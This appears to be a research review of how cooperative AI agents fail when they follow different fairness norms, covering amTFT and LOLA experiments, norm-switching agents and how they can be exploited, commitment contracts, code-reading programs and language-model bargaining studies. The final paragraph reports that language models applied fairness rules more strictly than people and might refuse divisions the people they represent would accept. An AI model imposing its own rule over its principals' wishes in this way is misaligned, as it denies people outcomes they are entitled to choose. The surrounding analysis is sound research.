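The other method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), comes from *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017). Copying a partner's last move works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a game like the Coin Game, cooperation and defection are long sequences of moves. An amTFT agent therefore judges its partner's moves by how much the partner gained from them.

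Before deployment, the agent learns a cooperative policy, which maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and a selfish policy to use as a punishment. It then plays as follows:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. After each move by its partner, it estimates how much more the partner will earn than if it had made the cooperative move, assuming that both cooperate from then on. Lerer and Peysakhovich call this difference the debit.
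3. It adds up the debits and continues to cooperate while the total is below a threshold.
4. When the total passes the threshold, it works out how many turns of punishment would cost the partner more than a set multiple of what the partner gained.
5. It uses the selfish policy for that many turns, resets the total to zero and returns to cooperation.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the multiple is 1.5. A partner who defects once in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1, which is above the threshold. In each round of mutual defection, the partner then gets 1 less than it would from mutual cooperation, so the agent punishes for two rounds. The threshold keeps the agent from punishing its partner for small errors in its own estimates.

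In the Coin Game, two amTFT agents earned an average of 63 points each, compared with 68 for two agents that always cooperated and 2 for two selfish ones. An amTFT agent's partner earned 33 points more by cooperating than by playing selfishly. Against an agent that always cooperated, a partner earned 41 points more by playing selfishly.

These results depend on Lerer and Peysakhovich's assumption that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the gains in the same way. Bargaining problems violate this assumption, so the players also have to agree on how to split the gains. The paper leaves open how they would do this, though it notes that a designer could replace the sum of payoffs with another goal.

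Stastny and colleagues let the cooperative policy maximise any welfare function the deployer chooses. They also replaced the selfish policy with one that minimises the partner's reward. They calculated debits from immediate rewards because long simulations gave noisy estimates that led agents to punish partners who had not defected.

### Testing agents with unfamiliar partners

The experiments used four games, two with a single cooperative outcome and two with several.

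| Game | Several ways to share the gains | Temptation to defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma** | No | Yes |
| **Coin Game** | No | Yes |
| **Repeated asymmetric concert game** | Yes | No |
| **Asymmetric Coin Game** | Yes | Yes |

In the asymmetric Coin Game, two coins appear at a time. The agents can take the Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together. Only the agent of the same colour can take the other coin, the Disagreement coin. The total payoff is highest if the agents always take the Cooperation coin, but one of them benefits more from doing so. Under a welfare function that gives weight to equality, the other agent therefore gets to take a Disagreement coin from time to time.

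For amTFT, the experiments compared the utilitarian welfare function with one that subtracts a penalty for inequality. In a single round of the concert game, the second function scores Bach at $5-3\beta$ and Stravinsky at 4, where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, so it favours Stravinsky if $\beta$ is above one third. For LOLA, the researchers sorted the agents after training by the welfare function their behaviour came closest to maximising.

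They then tested agents in self-play, with the partner they had trained with, and in cross-play, with a partner trained separately. Measuring success by one welfare function would have favoured agents that followed it. The researchers therefore gave each pair of policies $\pi$ a normalised score,

$$\max_{w}\; \frac{w(\pi) - w_{\text{fail}}}{w_{\text{best}} - w_{\text{fail}}},$$

where $w$ ranges over the welfare functions in the experiment, $w_{\text{fail}}$ is the value that $w$ gives to a failure to cooperate, and $w_{\text{best}}$ is the highest value that any pair of policies can reach. In the concert game, always meeting at Bach scores 1, as does always meeting at Stravinsky, and never meeting scores 0. Meeting at Bach in half the rounds and missing each other in the rest would score 0.5 by the utilitarian function.

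In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents usually cooperated in cross-play too. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents followed the same welfare function, and sharply when they followed different ones. In the concert game, LOLA pairs settled on different concerts in different training runs, so agents from different runs often failed to meet.

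The paper shows most of these comparisons only as charts, but gives figures for amTFT in the asymmetric Coin Game. Pairs of agents scored 0.82 in cross-play when both maximised the sum and 0.95 when both penalised inequality. With one agent of each type, the score was either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent held which norm.

The rules of the game may explain this difference. If the agent that gains more from Cooperation coins maximises the sum while its partner penalises inequality, the partner sometimes takes a Disagreement coin to even things out, and the first agent punishes this as defection. Stastny and colleagues observed agents punishing partners that were only following another impartial norm. If the agents swap norms, the one that gains less never takes the Disagreement coin, so the other has nothing to punish. On this reading, cooperation collapses when each agent holds the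 norm that favours itself, and self-interested deployers would probably choose those norms.

In the concert game, amTFT fails without punishing anyone. A partner that goes to Stravinsky while the agent goes to Bach gets 0 instead of 1. Because the partner gains nothing, its debit never rises, and the agent keeps choosing Bach. Stastny and colleagues therefore also built agents that can switch norms.

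### How strong the evidence is

In the concert game, agents trained to maximise the sum sometimes learned to meet at Stravinsky, and the researchers discarded them. This made sense for testing what happens when agents actually follow different norms. But the discarded agents would have coordinated well with egalitarian partners and badly with other agents trained to maximise the sum. Leaving them out therefore makes different training goals look more harmful than they were, and a shared goal look safer.

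The LOLA results for the asymmetric Coin Game provide little evidence about normative disagreement. Nearly all the trained agents behaved in an egalitarian way. The researchers labelled those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian", but the two groups hardly differed, and pairing agents from different groups caused little extra failure. The researchers also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to pick up coins competently. The clearest evidence of normative disagreement therefore comes from both methods in the concert game and from amTFT in the asymmetric Coin Game.

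The researchers also chose their training settings by how well agents did in self-play. Settings chosen for cross-play might have produced agents that did better with partners they had not trained with, though a deployer without access to other companies' agents could not have chosen settings that way. But the agents knew each other's rewards exactly. Real deployers may not know what the other side wants, which adds another source of failure.

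For amTFT, the researchers also assigned the conflicting norms themselves, so the experiments show what can happen when norms conflict, but not how often real deployers would choose conflicting ones.

### Agreeing on a norm beforehand

Torges argues that deployers who try to agree on a welfare function before training their agents face a bargaining problem themselves. He wrote his article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group where several of Stastny's co-authors worked. In the concert game, if both deployers adopt the sum, the row player's deployer gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both adopt the minimum, each gets 2. If they adopt different norms, both get 0, so the deployers face the same game as their agents. Leaving the choice to more capable agents would not avoid this, since those agents would also have to bargain over the norm.

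Torges nevertheless thinks that deployers are better placed to solve the problem than their agents, because they know less about which norm will favour them. Suppose each deployer thinks its agent is equally likely to end up in either role. It expects 2.5 if both adopt the sum, 2 if both adopt the minimum, and 0 if they differ. Both deployers therefore prefer the sum and have nothing to bargain over. An agreement would also largely enforce itself because, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a company that secretly broke it would lose by doing so.

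Timing affects whether deployers agree on a norm. If one visibly commits to a norm first, the other does best to adopt it. If they choose at the same time, they may choose different norms. In one equilibrium of the concert game, both players choose at random. They then go to different concerts five times in nine, and each earns less on average than under the norm they like less. If deployers release new versions repeatedly, each may hold out for its preferred norm. In the concert game, the column player's deployer would lose 1 per round by insisting on Stravinsky until the other side gave in, and gain 1 per round after that.

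Even deployers who agree on a norm may find it hard to build into their agents. A trained agent may contain no explicit welfare function, so Torges expects deployers to agree on features of training instead, such as the rewards or the environment. This can go wrong, as with the discarded agents in the concert game, which learned an egalitarian outcome from utilitarian training. Torges suggests that companies could train or test their agents together, or test each new agent against those already in use. The second approach could lead later developers to adapt to whoever came first, but it might also encourage companies to race to be first.

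Competition law may limit such agreements. Torges raises this as an open question for AI developers, but two rival shops that agreed in advance how their pricing agents should share the profits from high prices would be forming a cartel.

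## Agents that can switch norms, and how they can be exploited

Stastny and colleagues built agents that can notice when a partner is following a different norm and switch their own. This prevented most of the failures caused by normative disagreement, but it gives an advantage to partners that won't switch.

### Norms and norm-adaptive policies

As Stastny and colleagues define it, a norm for two players consists of three things for each player $i$:

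- a set of compliant policies, $\Pi_i^N$
- a test for deviation, $p_i$, which is true or false for every history $h$ of what the player has seen and done
- a set of punishment policies, $\Pi_i^p$

A player's policy $\pi_i$ is compatible with the norm if it acts like a compliant policy while the test is false and like a punishment policy when the test is true.

In the repeated concert game, one norm is that both players always go to Bach, and each keeps going even if the other goes elsewhere. This punishes the player who deviates, who gets 0 instead of 1. Another norm is the same but with Stravinsky. More generally, every equilibrium of a repeated game corresponds to a norm, with punishments that leave a player worse off for deviating.

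A norm-adaptive policy chooses between two or more norms depending on what has happened so far. An ordinary amTFT agent is not norm-adaptive, because the punishment it switches to is part of the same norm. The definition also allows norms about how to choose norms, such as "if we disagree, draw again at random", but deployers could disagree about those too.

### How the switching works

The norm-adaptive version of amTFT is called amTFT($W$), where $W$ is a list of welfare functions that the deployer is willing to accept. The agent plays as follows:

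1. It picks a welfare function from $W$, either at random or in order of preference, and follows the matching cooperative policy.
2. If its partner behaves differently from what that policy expects, it first checks whether the partner is simply following another welfare function. If so, it draws again from $W$.
3. If the partner is really defecting, it punishes, as ordinary amTFT does.

The agent first checks whether its partner is following a different fair norm, so that it doesn't punish the partner for doing so. Ordinary amTFT agents did punish such partners in the asymmetric Coin Game.

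Suppose two agents in the concert game each accept both the sum and the minimum, notice a mismatch after one round, and then draw again with equal chances. They match half the time, so they lose one round on average before they match. If each instead draws its own favourite 90% of the time, they match in only 18% of draws and lose between four and five rounds on average. Against a partner that never switches, an agent that draws its own favourite 90% of the time loses nine rounds on average.

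In the concert game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their lists shared no welfare function. The table shows normalised scores for the asymmetric Coin Game, where 1 is the best possible. Rows give the first agent's list and columns the second's.

| | Sum | Sum with inequality penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Sum with inequality penalty** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
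| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the worst pairing, making the second agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first flexible raised it to 0.91. But when both agents maximised the sum and one also accepted the other norm, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.69 in one role and rose to 0.85 in the other. Stastny and colleagues argue that a longer list of accepted norms leaves both players at least as well off. The fall may be noise, or the agent may sometimes have mistaken ordinary play for a different norm.

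An agent can switch only to norms on its deployer's list, and its rule for switching is fixed in advance rather than learned.

### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent, which accepts both norms, ends up following the norm of a partner that accepts only one. If the row player's agent accepts both norms and the column player's agent accepts only the minimum, they will settle on Stravinsky, which gives the row player 2 instead of 4. Each deployer therefore has a reason to shorten its agent's list of accepted norms. The table shows what the deployers get per round once their agents have stopped searching, assuming that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert.

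| | Column accepts only Stravinsky | Column accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Row accepts only Bach** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If the other side is flexible, a deployer gains by being stubborn. The row player gets 4 instead of 3, and the column player gets 2 instead of 1.5. If the other side is stubborn, a deployer does better by being flexible, because two stubborn sides get nothing. So there are two equilibria in which one side is stubborn and the other gives way. Because the deployers disagree about which is better, choosing the list is itself a bargaining problem.

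In another equilibrium, each deployer is stubborn a third of the time, and their agents fail to meet in one case in nine. When two players without flexible agents choose concerts at random in equilibrium, they fail to meet in five cases in nine, and their average payoffs are half as high. Flexibility therefore helps even when deployers choose it selfishly, but it does not eliminate failure.

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) found both effects in simulations of a similar game, in which two players choose between opera and football. One type of simulated human got its preferred outcome against every learning agent. When two players of that type met, each kept choosing its own favourite and both earned 0.

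A stubborn deployer resembles a Stackelberg leader facing a learner that adapts. This comparison is an inference that Stastny and colleagues do not make, but it is consistent with the payoffs in the concert game. The Stackelberg value there is 4 if the row player leads and 2 if the column player leads, which is what each gets by being stubborn with a flexible partner. These are also each player's highest payoffs in the game, so a leader cannot gain more by changing strategy over time, as it can against some no-regret learners in other games.

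Unlike a no-regret learner, which will accept almost any terms that are better than its alternatives, an amTFT($W$) agent accepts only outcomes that some welfare function on its list recommends. If the choice were between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), a no-regret row player would eventually give in to a partner that insisted on the second. An agent whose list contained only impartial welfare functions would not, because none of them recommends it. The list limits how bad a deal a partner can force on the agent, but the agent gets nothing from a partner that won't back down.

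### Testing the theoretical bound

In an appendix, Stastny and colleagues try to put a ceiling on what agents with different norms can earn together. Let $\pi^w$ and $\pi^{w'}$ be the pairs of policies that maximise welfare functions $w$ and $w'$, and suppose that both pairs are equilibria. If the first player follows $w$ and the second follows $w'$, the appendix states that for each player $i$

$$V_i(\pi_1^w, \pi_2^{w'}) \leq \min\{V_i(\pi^w),\, V_i(\pi^{w'})\}.$$

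Equilibrium alone does not give this much. In $\pi^{w'}$, the first player cannot gain by switching to $\pi_1^w$, and in $\pi^w$, the second player cannot gain by switching to $\pi_2^{w'}$. This yields one ceiling for each player:

$$V_1(\pi_1^w, \pi_2^{w'}) \leq V_1(\pi^{w'}), \qquad V_2(\pi_1^w, \pi_2^{w'}) \leq V_2(\pi^w).$$

If each player insists on its preferred norm, its ceiling is its value under the other player's norm. This is the lower of its two values, so the bound holds as stated. In the concert game, the ceilings are 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player.

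If each player follows the norm the other prefers, the ceiling is the higher of the two values and the stated bound can fail, as in the following game.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 1, 6 | 2, 1 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Meeting at either concert is an equilibrium. Meeting at Bach gives the highest sum of payoffs, and meeting at Stravinsky gives the highest minimum payoff. Suppose both players act generously, but the row player follows the sum and the column player follows the minimum. The row player then goes to Bach and gets 2, while the column player goes to Stravinsky and gets 1. The stated bound would limit the row player to 1.

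The gap only slightly weakens the argument about exploitation, because self-interested deployers would insist on their own norms. Suppose the row player's agent beats the ceilings by going along with any partner that insists on Stravinsky. The column player can then get 2 by insisting, so it has no reason to accept 1 at Bach. An agent that reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome with every partner therefore encourages its partners to insist on the outcomes they prefer.

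The ceilings are also optimistic. Stastny and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, agents that follow their norms perfectly with like-minded partners can still do very badly with agents that have different norms. They construct agents that permanently punish any departure from their norm. When two such agents have different norms, each soon departs from the other's, and both end up punishing. From then on, neither earns more than it could secure against a partner trying to minimise its payoff.

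### Binding agreements

Later work on commitment tries to reduce the harm from disagreement without settling who is right. A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement that leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have played. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) constructs such agreements from "token games". The players first choose tokens that have no intrinsic value, and a binding contract then turns each combination of tokens into real actions and payments. The token game must have the same strategic structure as the original game, so that nobody has a reason to play it differently.

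One of their theorems implies that such a contract exists for the concert game if the players can pay each other. If both choose the Stravinsky token, they go to Bach and the row player pays the column player 1, so the row player gets 3 instead of 2 and the column player still gets 2. If their tokens differ, the contract gives the row player 2 and the column player 0. If both choose Bach, nothing changes. The contract changes the row player's possible payoffs from 4, 2 and 0 to 4, 3 and 2. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2, so the row player's incentives have the same form as before. The column player's payoffs stay the same.

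The players cannot simply agree to go to Bach whenever their tokens differ and share the total of 5, because a mismatch would then hurt the column player less, and that player might hold out for Stravinsky more often. To benefit both players, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that they always take the outcome with the highest total and promise the surplus to an outsider, who pays them a fixed sum in advance.

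They also searched for safe Pareto improvements in 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 actions. Allowing payments in token games made improvements much more common and larger. But a game often has several improvements, and the players may prefer different ones, so they have to bargain over which to use. Payments tended to make this bargaining harder because they let one side take a larger share of the gain. The method also assumes that players treat the token game exactly like the original, which an agent trained only on payoffs of 4, 2 and 0 might not do.

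### Agents that can read each other's code

Disclosure is another possible remedy. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other's code, and neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* presents the simplest example for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. A more robust version by Caspar Oesterheld cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does what the other program would do against it.

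Neither program settles a disagreement about norms. Deployers with different norms would not write identical code. Two programs of the second type that started from different concerts would copy each other back and forth. If they drew their random numbers separately, they would meet only about half the time.

Open code could still make flexibility safer. A deployer could submit an agent that accepts both norms only if its partner does too, and otherwise insists on its own. A stubborn partner would then get 0 instead of exploiting the agent, so two such agents could sustain the payoffs of 3 and 1.5. But the row player's deployer could instead submit an agent that always insists on Bach, and the best reply to that is to accept Bach. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out more generally that commitment devices can support many outcomes, but the players still have to agree on one.

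*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) combines the two remedies with programs that renegotiate to limit the damage when players fail to coordinate in a bargaining problem.

Reading code has also been unreliable in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the top finishers in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was so fragile. Language models may do better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it. A more basic problem, raised in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), is that companies may be unwilling or unable to reveal their agents' strategies or source code.

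### Debating what is fair

Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to discuss the principles behind different welfare functions and choose one together. The closest experiment is in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026). Two language-model agents debated for three rounds how to divide scarce hospital resources, such as intensive-care beds and nursing hours, among eight patients. One agent consulted texts on an ethical framework, such as one that judges a plan by how the worst-off patient fares. Its partner had either no assigned framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over medical need. The experiment ran 600 debates, covering every combination of 50 sets of patients, six frameworks and two kinds of partner.

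The agents influenced each other but did not converge. When the first agent's framework gave priority to the worst-off patient, its final plans met an average of 59% of that patient's needs after debating a biased partner and 67% after debating a neutral one. The biased partner's final plans met only 6% of those needs. Chaki and colleagues conclude that debate moderates bias without eliminating it.

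The experiment shows how hard it is to give an agent a norm by instruction. Agents told to maximise total benefit scored 5.17 on expected survival, the measure designed for that framework, while agents told to give priority to the disadvantaged scored 5.54. The experiment does not test normative disagreement, because the agents never had to defend two different fair norms against each other. Each agent also submitted its own final plan, so there was no penalty for failing to agree.

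Other researchers avoid the question by choosing the norm in advance. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, trained a system to propose divisions that maximise the Nash welfare function. It reached 99% of the best possible value on synthetic problems, and 54% and 89% on two sets of human negotiations. Such a system is useful to deployers who have already agreed on the Nash function.

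### Coordination between language models

A test of normative disagreement needs two agents that follow different fair norms and both lose if they fail to agree. Recent experiments on language models mostly test whether models can coordinate or bargain well.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on pure coordination problems. Players succeed by choosing the same one of several equally good answers without communicating, and fairness plays no part. The team used 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and ran each question 90 times with the answers in different orders. When told to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Asking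 for the most culturally relevant answer raised the models to or above the human level, while more reasoning did not help.

The same study includes a bargaining game in which the players' interests conflict. Two players look at disks on a board, and for each disk, both decide which of them should get it. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if not, both lose a fifth of that value. GPT-oss-120B, the larger of two OpenAI models, played against the recorded choices of students. With ordinary instructions, the model earned 28.5 on average and the students 32.0. With a "greedy" prompt, both earned slightly less, 27.3 and 31.5. Because the students' choices were recorded beforehand, they could not give in to a greedy model or exploit a generous one.

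Repeated versions of the concert game give mixed results. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the last rounds, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. The study reports results for each model separately, which is closer to self-play than to play between differently trained agents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from different companies and generations, using payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10). That game is symmetric, so every impartial welfare function supports the same fair coin toss, and a failure to coordinate would not show that the models disagree about fairness.

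### Bargaining skill and fairness

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading experiment in which groups of three exchanged coloured chips that each player valued differently. The 216 human participants earned real money, and language models then played from the same starting positions. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o 62%, but people proposed trades that looked fair and were often rejected, while GPT-4o made concessions that other copies of it usually accepted. Because people played only with people and models only with copies of themselves, the study could not show whether these styles would clash. Mixed groups would have been closer to a test of normative disagreement.

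Two other studies bear on whether language models could use flexibility well. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told some agents what their partners valued. These agents understood this early on but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the result. An agent that correctly identifies its partner's norm may likewise respond badly to it. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) had models buy from sellers that begged, insulted them or refused nearly every offer. General-purpose models lost most or all of their gains under this pressure, while a model trained for price bargaining kept a profit. This tests resistance to exploitation, but the sellers used tactics rather than following a fair norm.

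Driving experiments come closer, because they vary what each side is told about fairness. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), language-model agents told to be either fair or aggressive bargained over road space. They reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials, and generally less often when both were aggressive. *Sharing the Road* (2026), a related study, found that agreement rates differed by 29 percentage points depending on whether only the agent for self-driving cars or only the agent for human drivers was fair. It also mattered which agent held which norm in the asymmetric Coin Game, but both agents there followed impartial norms, whereas a fair agent facing an aggressive one is a conflict between fairness and self-interest.

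Agents built on the same model may never disagree about norms. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinate better with each other. If most deployers used a few models, their agents could inherit a common norm that nobody agreed to. This could be a problem, because the models tested in *Fair Like Us?* (2026) applied fairness rules more strictly than people do and almost never gave up value to another agent, while people's own judgements varied widely. Agents that share such a rule might refuse the same divisions everywhere, including ones that many of the people they represent would accept.
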